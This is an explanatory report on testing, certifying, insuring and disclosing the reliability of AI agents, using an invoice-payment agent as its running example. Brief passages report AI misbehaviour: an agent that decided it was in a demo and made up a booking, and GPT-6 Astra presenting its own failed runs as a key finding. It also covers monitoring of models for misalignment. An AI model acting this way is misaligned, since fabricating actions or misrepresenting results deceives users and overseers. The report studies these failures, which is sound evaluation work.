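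Tests on past invoices can't show how suppliers will respond to the agent's emails, or what clerks will do when it asks them a question. In the next stage, the agent prepares payments for new invoices, and a clerk approves each one. The agent's bank login only lets it prepare payments. In Epoch AI's February essay, a researcher let an agent copy an article into the group's newsletter, and at one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than 10,000 subscribers. The agent didn't click it, but a login that could only save drafts would have made sending impossible.

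The company should record what the agent proposed before the clerk corrected it, so that the results still apply once the clerk steps back.

The company should also test the clerk, in case the clerk has started approving payments without checking them. It could add 20 wrong drafts to the queue over a month, with a block at the bank so that none can go out. If the clerk catches 16 of them, the catch rate is about 80%, and an agent that prepares 12 wrong payments a month would get two or three past the clerk.

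If both do well, the company can give the agent more freedom step by step, perhaps starting with payments under €500 to suppliers the company has paid for years.

### Agents that pass and then fail

*The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a survey of 157 enterprises published in July by the technology news site VentureBeat, found that in the past year half had seen an agent or another feature built on a language model pass their tests and then fail a customer. A quarter had seen this more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint, made by 29%, was that its results matched real outcomes poorly.

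In August the figure was 61%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). That figure covers only organisations that test before launch, while the earlier one covers all respondents, so this isn't necessarily a rise. Both figures are shares of organisations, not failure rates for agents, so a company with one failure among 50 agents counts the same as a company whose only agent failed.

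The same surveys asked whether organisations let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results, without human review. Among organisations using autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. But Plumb notes that the two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in that one month. Actual use can hardly have grown that fast, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than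 their views on human review.

The surveys don't show why agents that passed later failed. One likely reason is that the test cases were too easy. A company may run its pilot in its best-organised department, or choose tasks with clear answers because they are easier to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment for Epoch, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

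Close support from the seller can have a similar effect. Suppose the invoice agent gets stuck on 60 invoices a month during the pilot, and the seller's engineer quietly sorts out 40 of them, leaving 20 for the clerk. When the engineer leaves, the clerk has to handle all 60, even though the agent hasn't changed. The company should have the seller log every intervention, and should run the last few weeks of the pilot without interventions.

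A model update can make a pilot's results out of date. In Epoch's October test, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied, but in November their successors were 17 points apart. A buyer can keep 300 past invoices that the seller never sees and rerun the agent on them after every update. This will reveal a serious decline but could easily miss a rare new error.

Finally, customers don't behave like testers, so a polite tester might never find some problems. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a customer with a delayed laptop order demanded the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to reveal. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models handled the order correctly in every run but never met all the safety criteria.

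Simulated users can also make a test too easy. In another run, the language model playing the customer invented a flight number and a confirmation code, and the agent carried on as if the booking were real. A few agents noticed they were in a test. One couldn't open the booking site, concluded it was in a demo environment, and decided to make up a reservation. Baek and colleagues saw this rarely and in only one scenario, but it's a good reason to make the replay of old invoices look like ordinary work, down to the dates and supplier names.

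## Certificates and insurance for AI agents

A buyer that can't run a pilot may rely on a certificate instead, assuming that someone else has already tested the agent. The seller might offer a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate, but of the three, only AIUC-1 requires tests of how the agent behaves.

### What the auditors examine

In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, accountants check whether a company's security controls worked over 6 to 12 months, according to 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells security tests. They might check that the invoice agent's seller promptly removed former employees' logins, and they might read the results of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. This protects buyers, since a thief in the seller's systems could reach every customer's bank details. But SOC 2 doesn't cover the risks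 specific to agents, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser's review of the newest of the three.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier looks at an organisation's policies, governance structures and management processes, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by the audit firm Schellman. A seller with a careful procedure for investigating wrong payments could earn this certificate even if its agent makes many of them.

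| Document | What the auditor examines | Required tests of the agent's behaviour | Failure rate on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The company's security controls over 6 to 12 months | None | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages AI | None | Not stated |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent's safeguards, with the policies and records around them | Attempts to make the agent fail, at least every three months | Not stated |

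### How an agent earns an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025, planning to offer a standard, audits, and insurance priced by how safe an agent is, according to Fortune (2025). More than 100 security executives from large companies advised on the standard, and Microsoft, Cisco and others contributed technical knowledge, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing.

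AIUC updates the standard every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces that month's release, which has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
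| Reliability | 4 | Block tool calls that the agent has no authority to make |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the agent's actions |
| Society | 2 | Prevent people from using the agent for cyberattacks |

Some of the 51 requirements are optional, including flagging risky outputs for a person to review and letting users pause or stop the agent. Each requirement includes controls that a company should have and others that it may add. To block unauthorised tool calls, for example, the invoice agent's seller should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its payments and log every call. Human approval of sensitive payments is optional, so an agent can earn the certificate without it.

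Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the seller's safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent, and the auditor examines the evidence. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Other auditors include Sensiba and BSI, the British standards body, which describes its service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

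The tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios based on real failures. Mindgard notes that many are variations on the same attack, so a buyer should ask how many involve the tools and permissions its own agent will have.

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing of the agent's behaviour at least every three months. The tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's job, other serious risks the company has identified, hallucinations and tool calls. None of these six requirements sets a maximum failure rate. For hallucinations, the company has to appoint qualified testers, test every quarter, and record the results and what it did about them. A company could meet this requirement whether its agent invents facts in 1% of tests or in 10%. AIUC may still apply its own limits when deciding whether to issue a certificate.

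The tests could also miss the invoice agent's most expensive mistake, which is paying the wrong supplier from the approved list. The agent makes that payment with a permitted tool and within its payment limit, so a test for unauthorised actions may not catch it. The seller can add wrong payments to its list of serious risks, and the testers would then have to look for them.

### What the buyer sees

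Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certified company gets a certificate, a badge for its website, and an audit report that includes the test results. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report as well as the badge, but a pitch jury will probably see only the badge.

One requirement discourages sellers from publishing their results. Under it, companies should limit public disclosure of technical details that could help attackers, such as performance metrics. This limit makes sense for a list of successful attacks, but an agent's error rate on invoices is much less useful to a criminal. The requirement covers only public release, so a seller can still show its figures to a buyer in confidence.

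ElevenLabs, an AI voice company and the first to earn the certificate, announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". The announcement didn't include the number of failures. If there were none and the tests were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.05%. If 58 tests failed, the rate would be about 1%. Either figure would apply only to tests like these, many of which were deliberate attacks, not to ordinary calls.

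### Why an insurer would want the true failure rate

An auditor keeps its fee even if the agent later fails, but an insurer has to pay for the damage, so the insurer has a strong reason to find out how often the agent fails.

Suppose an insurer covers companies that each pay 12,000 invoices a year, and each misdirected payment costs the insurer €1,000 on average. An agent that misdirects one payment in 500 costs the insurer €24,000 a year, while one that misdirects one in 5,000 costs €2,400. If the insurer can't tell them apart and expects equal numbers of each, it has to charge each company at least €13,200. Companies with the better agent may decide that this is too expensive and go without insurance. The insurer is then left with the worse agents and has to raise its price towards €24,000.

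Economists call this adverse selection. An insurer that knew the failure rates could cover the better agent's users for a little over €2,400, which would give sellers a financial reason to reduce errors. Insurance can also make companies careless, since the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers can limit this by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are withdrawing from AI largely because they can't see how their customers use it. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025, most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, so a company that uses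 an agent has reason to check whether its insurance will still cover the agent's mistakes after the next renewal.

A few insurers already base policies on measured accuracy or error rates. Munich Re sells one that pays when an AI system fails to meet an agreed rate. The insurer and policyholder have to define an error and set the rate before they sign, which is more than most procurement questionnaires require.

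But an insurer that knows an agent's failure rate isn't obliged to publish it and may prefer to keep it from competitors. It also has little reason to measure failures that its policy doesn't cover.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. CSIS adds that these insurers never developed ways to inspect their customers' security or systematically pooled data on incidents. Insurers of AI agents could repeat these mistakes if they accept a certificate without asking for the results behind it.

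### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had become the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents for work such as customer support and sales.

Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The only more specific account, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. It describes cover for data leaks and for financial losses caused by hallucinations.

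ElevenLabs' announcement leaves out the insurer's name, the coverage limit, the exclusions and the premium. CSIS puts AIUC's maximum cover at $50 million per policyholder. No claim appears to have become public, so there is no evidence yet of how readily the insurer pays claims.

A business that uses one of these agents needs those details. If the agent quotes a customer the wrong price, the business should know whether it can claim on the policy directly or has to seek compensation from ElevenLabs first. It should also know the policy's limit, because one fault can affect many agents on a shared platform. If a fault affected 1% of the three million agents and the policy had the full $50 million limit, about $1,700 would be available per affected agent.

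ElevenLabs' certificate doesn't automatically cover the agents its customers build. The company says these agents start "up to 75% of the way towards certification". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular deployment has the right settings and controls.

### Who pays the auditor, and who sells the insurance

A seller chooses its own auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility, and that the same could happen to AIUC-1. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market for SOC 2 reports to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. It is a press release from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and it doesn't establish that any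 auditor signed a report without doing the work.

Schellman says it only assesses companies and never advises them, so it has no advisory business to protect. The two older schemes also have outside supervision. The American accountants' institute governs SOC 2, and according to ICAEW, a British accountants' body, a new standard sets rules on skills and independence for firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. By contrast, AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

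AIUC has a potential conflict of interest because it writes the standard, helps sellers prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. If it made the tests stricter, it could lose business at every stage. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

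AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC designs and prices the policies while a licensed insurer pays the claims. It also says, from the same reports, that AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on losses. Suppose the commission is 20% of a €100,000 premium. A €1 million claim would cost the insurer ten times the premium, but AIUC might lose little more than its €20,000 commission and some of the insurer's trust. AIUC needs that trust because it can't sell policies without an insurer.

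AIUC's defenders can also point to product safety testing. Manufacturers have long paid laboratories to test electrical goods, and shoppers rely on the labels. Insurers have also set safety standards. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the body behind many American fire codes in 1896, and car insurers funded a crash-test institute founded in 1959. So a test can be useful even when someone with a financial interest pays for it. But insurers fund the crash-test institute, not the carmakers whose cars it tests, and it publishes ratings that let buyers compare cars.

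These conflicts will matter more if certificates gain legal force. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which certification by approved private organisations would help AI companies defend themselves in court, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay, which is mainly about developers of the most advanced models, argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risks.

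### Different agents with the same badge

An agent that misdirects one payment in 500 and an agent that misdirects one in 5,000 could hold the same certificate. The seller of the more reliable agent gains nothing from the difference unless buyers read the audit reports or an insurer charges less to cover it.

A shared minimum still helps a small company where nobody can interpret a technical report. For instance, it can rule out an agent that has no payment cap or keeps no logs. But the vendor decides which agent to submit, and Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

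The agent may also have changed since the audit. Fini, another seller of customer-service agents, points out that an edited instruction or an outdated help article can alter an agent's behaviour without any new code. A laboratory that approves a kettle, by contrast, can expect the factory to keep making the same kettle.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months. Suppose an update the day after a test raises the invoice agent's rate of misdirected payments from one in 5,000 to one in 500. The company will process about 3,000 invoices before the next test, so about six payments will go to the wrong account.

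The standard requires a named person at the seller to approve significant changes, such as a new model or a 10% shift in test performance. An agent whose success rate fell from 97% to 90% would stay within that margin, even though its failure rate had more than tripled.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended that banks reassess an agent after any significant change to its model, instructions, tools or payment authority. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test. A buyer can require the seller by contract to report a failed test within days and to send the results of every quarterly test, including the number of failures and the version tested.

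## Standard formats for disclosing agent reliability

A disclosure format specifies what a seller must report about an agent, so that buyers can judge the results themselves rather than learn only that the agent passed, as they would from a certificate. It sets what the disclosure describes, which measures it includes, the test conditions, who did the measuring, and when the disclosure expires. Without a standard format, two sellers can count different things and both call the result a failure rate.

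### From model cards to deployments

In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe an AI model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations. Developers later extended the practice to system cards, which cover a model and the software around it. Hsu and colleagues, who pointed out the gap in American banking guidance, trace their proposal to these documents and to FactSheets, a 2019 plan for standard declarations by suppliers of AI services.

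A model card or system card can help a startup choose a model or a buyer draw up a shortlist, but its writers can't know which tools, logins and limits a customer will add. OpenAI's system card for Operator, for example, couldn't cover the payment cards saved in Geoffrey Fowler's grocery accounts. The AI Agent Index found that most sellers of agents publish no internal safety results.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

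In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues circulated a working draft of the Agent Reliability Profile, a format for AI agents in financial services. MLCommons, a nonprofit known for AI benchmarks, sponsors the work. Each profile contains a claim that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary, and the evidence for that claim. The claim must be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong.

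The boundary consists of the agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The five tiers of autonomy differ in what the agent does alone and who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | The invoice agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to | Shows which order an invoice matches |
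| T1 | Carries out single actions on request | The person | Fills in one payment form when a clerk asks |
| T2 | Carries out tasks with several steps, but a person approves every action that matters | The person | Prepares each payment for a clerk to approve |
| T3 | Handles whole tasks and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a set warning sign | The person, after a handover | Pays most invoices and passes doubtful ones to a clerk |
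| T4 | Works without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which moves to a safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Pays every invoice under €5,000 and stops if the bank connection fails |

If nobody has specified an agent's limits or who takes over from it, it gets the status U, for "unprofiled".

The difference between T2 and T3 depends on how reviewers behave. If a clerk approves every payment within two seconds and never rejects one, Hsu and colleagues would classify the invoice agent as T3, even though its settings require approval. They would look at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and how many planted errors they catch. They haven't yet tested which thresholds to use, so two assessors could still put the same clerk in different tiers.

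The setting, or "operational design domain" (a term from automated driving), includes the use case, the data, the customers, the country and the consequences of failure. An agent should detect when a request falls outside its setting, and then stop or ask for help. A profile lists which of twelve classes of action are permitted and which are prohibited. The classes range from reading records to creating other agents. Moving money is among the irreversible actions. The controls come from a catalogue of 55, including payment caps, approval steps and a tested off switch. Hsu and colleagues let each organisation choose its controls, but want tests to show that they work.

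Hsu and colleagues set minimum results, which they call floors. Failing any floor blocks a profile, however good the other results are. In their example of an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime, one floor is that the agent invents no facts in a draft report. A floor of zero failures is stricter when the agent is tested over more runs, but Hsu and colleagues leave the number of runs open in their draft.

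The tests should cover routine work, requests just outside the agent's setting, broken tools, hostile text and slow handovers to people. A profile lists the results separately, without an overall score, and identifies any untested conditions. It doesn't cover cybersecurity, fairness or data protection, so a buyer would still need the usual security questionnaire.

The profiles in both of the draft's worked examples expire after one month, or sooner if something important changes. A profile normally becomes void if the agent takes on a new kind of work or a more consequential class of action, if someone removes a critical control, or if a new model or harness could change the agent's behaviour. In another example, a vendor releases a new model for a bank's payments agent, and the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. These rules are much stricter than a 12-month certificate.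 They also cost more to follow, since a seller that updates its agent every two weeks may have to retest it that often.

Profiles have three levels of evidence. For a Level 1 (asserted) profile, software compiles the organisation's documents and settings and a named owner signs the result, but nobody runs the agent. For a Level 2 (validated) profile, the organisation tests the agent in its own environment. For a Level 3 (verified) profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests in that environment. Each of the four parts of the boundary gets its own level, and the lowest of the four is the profile's headline level. An agent with independently tested payment limits but an untested approval step therefore has a headline level of 1.

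Even Level 1 can be useful, because each entry shows whether it comes from a measurement, a check of the settings, a document or a person's word. If company policy gives an agent read-only access but its login can also change records, the profile has to show the conflict. But a founder can truthfully tell a jury that the company has an Agent Reliability Profile even if nobody has tested the agent, so jurors should find out the profile's level.

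The format is still mainly a proposal. Hsu and colleagues give illustrative examples and say the next step is to compile profiles of real deployments. They haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, so nobody can properly issue a Level 3 profile yet. They plan to abandon the project if Level 1 profiles turn out to be too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

### Why profiles are hard to compare

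A profile describes a deployment because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on its access. This makes the profile more accurate for the organisation that runs the agent, but less useful to a buyer comparing products.

For example, the invoice agent that struggles with foreign invoices would fail 3.9% of the time at a company with few foreign invoices and 21% of the time at a company with many. A buyer who saw the 21% next to a competitor's 10% could reject the better agent.

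To allow comparisons, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark result. An independent assessor would run agents in a shared environment with hidden test cases that change over time. The result wouldn't raise a profile's level, because a shared environment always differs from the real one. They think the benchmark would probably be the most expensive part of the plan, and they haven't built it. Until someone does, a buyer can use profiles to compare what sellers permit, block and test, and then run the finalists on the same past invoices.

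The draft also offers a baseline profile as a partial solution for platforms on which customers build thousands of agents. The baseline covers only what no agent on the platform can do, such as move money without approval. A single counterexample voids the baseline and every profile that relies on it. A platform could publish a baseline even if it can't give one failure rate for all its customers' agents.

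### Test protocols and public standards

The Evaluation Context Protocol, which Wattamwar and colleagues published in August 2026, standardises how testers collect evidence, so it could supply results for a profile. It is a set of messages between an agent and the software that tests it. The software can start the agent, move it forward one step, and reset it between tasks. After each step, the agent returns its visible answer, the tools it called, the details it entered, and a short explanation of its actions.

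Suppose the invoice agent says it paid the right supplier but entered another supplier's account number. A test that checks only the answer would pass it, while a test under this protocol can check the account number and fail the run. However, the record of a tool call doesn't yet include the tool's reply, so the tester can't see whether the bank accepted the payment. The software also doesn't calculate pass^k, and its reports have no digital signature, so anyone who handles a report could edit it. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to fix all three problems.

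Developers can already use the protocol with agents built on four common frameworks, but Wattamwar and colleagues call it experimental and report no use at scale outside their own testing. They also have no evidence yet that it finds more defects than testing only the final answer.

Public bodies are working on related problems, but as Hsu and colleagues describe these efforts, none gives sellers a standard way to report how often their agents fail. They say the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an initiative on AI agents that prioritizes security tests, agَents' identity and interoperability. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority, and in March a report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems in use. Its older AI Risk Management Framework sets no metric or threshold for reliability.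 In July, Singapore's financial regulator and industry partners published a model for checking an agent's identity, authority and limits before each action. These efforts could help stop a bad payment or show which agent made it.

### A one-page disclosure for the invoice agent

A startup could fit the essentials on one page without waiting for a standard. This hypothetical example follows the structure of the Agent Reliability Profile and adds a record of live use. It describes the agent at an existing customer, Customer A.

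| Line | Entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Version 4.2, with the exact release of its model, at Customer A since 1 April | Investor and buyer, by asking Customer A |
| Autonomy | T2: a clerk approves every payment. In June the clerk caught 16 of 20 planted errors | Investor and buyer, from the approval log |
| Setting | Invoices in euros from suppliers on Customer A's list | Jury, by comparing it with the pitch; buyer, by comparing it with its own invoices |
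| Permitted actions | Read invoices and orders; prepare payments of up to €5,000 | Investor and buyer, from the settings of the bank login |
| Blocked actions | Send payments; change supplier records | Jury, by telling the agent to try one on stage; investor and buyer, from the settings |
| Test | 200 of Customer A's March invoices, drawn at random, five runs each in a copy of its systems, with no retries and no memory between runs | Investor and buyer, from the test logs |
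| Results | Of 1,000 runs, 941 correct, 47 passed to a clerk and 12 wrong, including two with the wrong account. 81% of invoices correct all five times | Jury, for the arithmetic only; investor, from the test logs; buyer, by repeating the test on its own invoices |
| Exclusions | 12 runs repeated because the bank's test server was down. No other version tried on these invoices | Investor and buyer, from the test logs |
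| Minimum result | No attempt at a blocked action in any run: passed | Investor and buyer, from the test logs |
| Live use | April to June: 3,000 invoices and 41 wrong drafts, of which the clerk caught 33. Eight wrong payments worth €9,400, of which €7,900 came back | Investor and buyer, from bank records, if Customer A agrees |
| Seller's staff | Engineers corrected 15 of the 3,000 invoices before the clerk saw them | Investor and buyer, from the access logs |
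| Measured by | Customer A's finance team, with the seller's engineers. No independent assessor | Investor and buyer, by calling Customer A |
| Expiry | 31 July, or any change to the model, instructions, tools, limits or approval step | Jury, for the date; buyer, from a list of changes |

A juror can verify few of these lines directly but can check whether they are consistent. The clerk caught 80% of the planted errors and 33 of the 41 real ones, which is about the same rate. If the seller instead claimed that no wrong payment had gone out, the juror could question it, because a clerk who misses one planted error in five would have only about a 1 in 9,400 chance of catching all 41 real ones.

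The buyer can also see how much the result depends on the clerk's approval. About one payment in 375 went wrong with approval, but about one in 73 would have gone wrong without it. This page wouldn't apply to a buyer that plans to let the agent pay on its own, because that would be a different deployment.

### What the public version can leave out

Many of these entries depend on logs that the public can't see, and without them even a long public document can give the wrong impression. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and includes a detailed appendix on how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company.

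Anthropic gave the internal version of its Risk Report to METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

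Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. They worked only from the internal report, which gave them a fuller account of the monitoring, but they didn't inspect the monitoring itself. A buyer who has seen a seller's confidential test report but not the logs is in a similar position.

In March, METR had also received a version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five passages that were missing from the public one (METR, 2026). It had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose whether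 its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A public version can also make a result look more certain than it is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

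Outside reviewers need both access and a specific claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or disprove. She is writing about the risk of people losing control of AI, which has no settled measure. A company selling an invoice-processing agent can make such claims more easily, because it and the buyer can usually agree on whether a payment went to the wrong account.

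### What sellers can reasonably withhold

Sellers have good reasons to keep some information private. A list of the hidden instructions that got past an agent's defences would help attackers. An agent's own instructions and checks may be much of what a startup owns. Customers' invoices contain prices and bank details that the seller has no right to publish. If a startup has only three customers, even a description of the customer in the test could identify it.

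These reasons apply much less to the counts. A seller can disclose that three of 200 attacks succeeded without describing the three, although a high number might attract more attackers.

The two proposed formats also protect some secrets. Wattamwar and colleagues let an agent provide evidence for its actions without revealing the model's raw reasoning, because they think developers of closed models would otherwise have no incentive to take part. Hsu and colleagues would allow an independent assessor to work on the organisation's premises, so its data don't have to leave. They also want each profile to include hashes of the underlying files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. A buyer that gets the hash of a test log in July can confirm in December that the seller hasn't edited the log since, but not that the log was accurate to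 begin with.

A seller can therefore publish the counts and show serious buyers the details under a confidentiality agreement, which AIUC-1's limits on public disclosure also allow. The invoice agent's seller could put its one-page disclosure on its website and let a buyer read the logs of the 12 wrong drafts. METR's terms in November are a useful model for the agreement. The seller would mark what it removed from the public version, and the buyer could say publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusions. The buyer should also be free to show the details to its auditor and insurer.

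This arrangement works less well for small companies, which may have nobody who can interpret the logs. Under a stricter agreement, a buyer who finds that the logs look worse than the public page can't warn the next buyer. A pitch jury will normally see only the public page, but a juror can ask whether anyone outside the company has read the full version, and whether that person is free to say if the page is a fair summary.

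## Would standard disclosure make deployment safer?

Any seller of an AI agent could publish a one-page disclosure tomorrow, but few publish anything close to it. Of the 13 most autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index, only four came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Supporters of a standard format expect it to end this silence and push the market towards safer agents. Their argument has four premises:

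1. The disclosed measures separate safer agents from less safe ones.
2. Buyers read the measures and act on them.
3. Vendors respond by improving their agents, not by gaming the measures.
4. Buyers don't cancel out the gain by trusting the agents too much.

All four conditions have to hold at least roughly. Even a precise measure changes nothing if nobody reads it, and wide readership does little good if sellers can fake the measure. There is hardly any direct evidence on AI agents yet, but economists have studied disclosure in other markets for decades.

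### Lemons and silence

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of "lemons", or bad used cars, to describe what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a reliable invoice agent costs €3,000 a month to provide and is worth €4,000 to a buyer, while an unreliable one costs €500 and is worth €1,000. If there are equal numbers of each and buyers can't tell which is which, buyers will pay at most the average value, €2,500. The reliable agent's seller would lose money at that price and withdraw, leaving only the unreliable agents on the market.

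In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie apply the argument to restaurants. Owners can't profit from clean kitchens that diners never see, so they have little reason to invest in them.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers can solve this problem themselves. The best seller discloses to stand apart from the rest, which lowers buyers' opinion of those still silent, so the next best seller discloses too. Dranove and Jin (2010) call this "unraveling" in their review of the research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

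Suppose five vendors sell invoice agents with failure rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, and buyers assume that each vendor that doesn't disclose its rate has the average rate of all the vendors that don't.

| Vendors still silent | Rate that buyers assume for them | Best silent vendor | Does it gain by disclosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% | 6% | 2% | Yes |
| 4, 6, 8 and 10% | 7% | 4% | Yes |
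| 6, 8 and 10% | 8% | 6% | Yes |
| 8 and 10% | 9% | 8% | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | No |

Buyers now know the worst vendor's failure rate even if it stays silent. If the market for agents worked this way, a disclosure rule would be unnecessary.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. For agents, the trouble lies mainly in four conditions.

Buyers must be able to verify the results. They can't do this from the seller's website, so a vendor with a 10% failure rate could publish 2%. A state can challenge a suspicious figure, as Texas did with Pieces, but that case ended without establishing the true figure.

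Disclosure must also be cheap, which it isn't for rare failures or for agents that change often. Suppose disclosure costs each vendor as much as it would gain from looking 1.5 percentage points better. The vendors at 2, 4 and 6% still disclose. The vendor at 8% would look only one point better by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the worst vendor.

Buyers have to know whether a vendor has measured its failure rate, because even a vendor with nothing to hide may be silent if it has never run the tests. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each of the five failure rates (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%), and only one of each pair has tested its agent. The tested vendors at 2, 4 and 6% disclose. Buyers then assume an average of about 6.9% for the other seven, so the tested vendors at 8 and 10% can hide among those that never tested. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) describes this kind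 of partial disclosure and traces it to a 1985 model by Dye. Buyers of agents clearly don't know which vendors have tested, as the ambiguous empty entries in the AI Agent Index showed.

Finally, buyers must be suspicious when a seller discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this kind of suspicion in an experimental game. One player chose whether to disclose private information, and another then had to act. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, and the informed players' expectations about them were accurate on average.

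If buyers of agents make the same mistake and always assume that a silent vendor is average, at 6%, the two best vendors disclose and the two worst stay silent. A game is much simpler than a procurement review, where professionals can demand an answer. But a company that buys an invoice agent every few years gets very little feedback, because it never learns how the vendors it rejected would have performed.

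A standard form could help with the last two conditions by making every vendor write "not tested" or "not disclosed" on any line it would otherwise leave blank. A column on VoxEU similarly concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what non-disclosure means.

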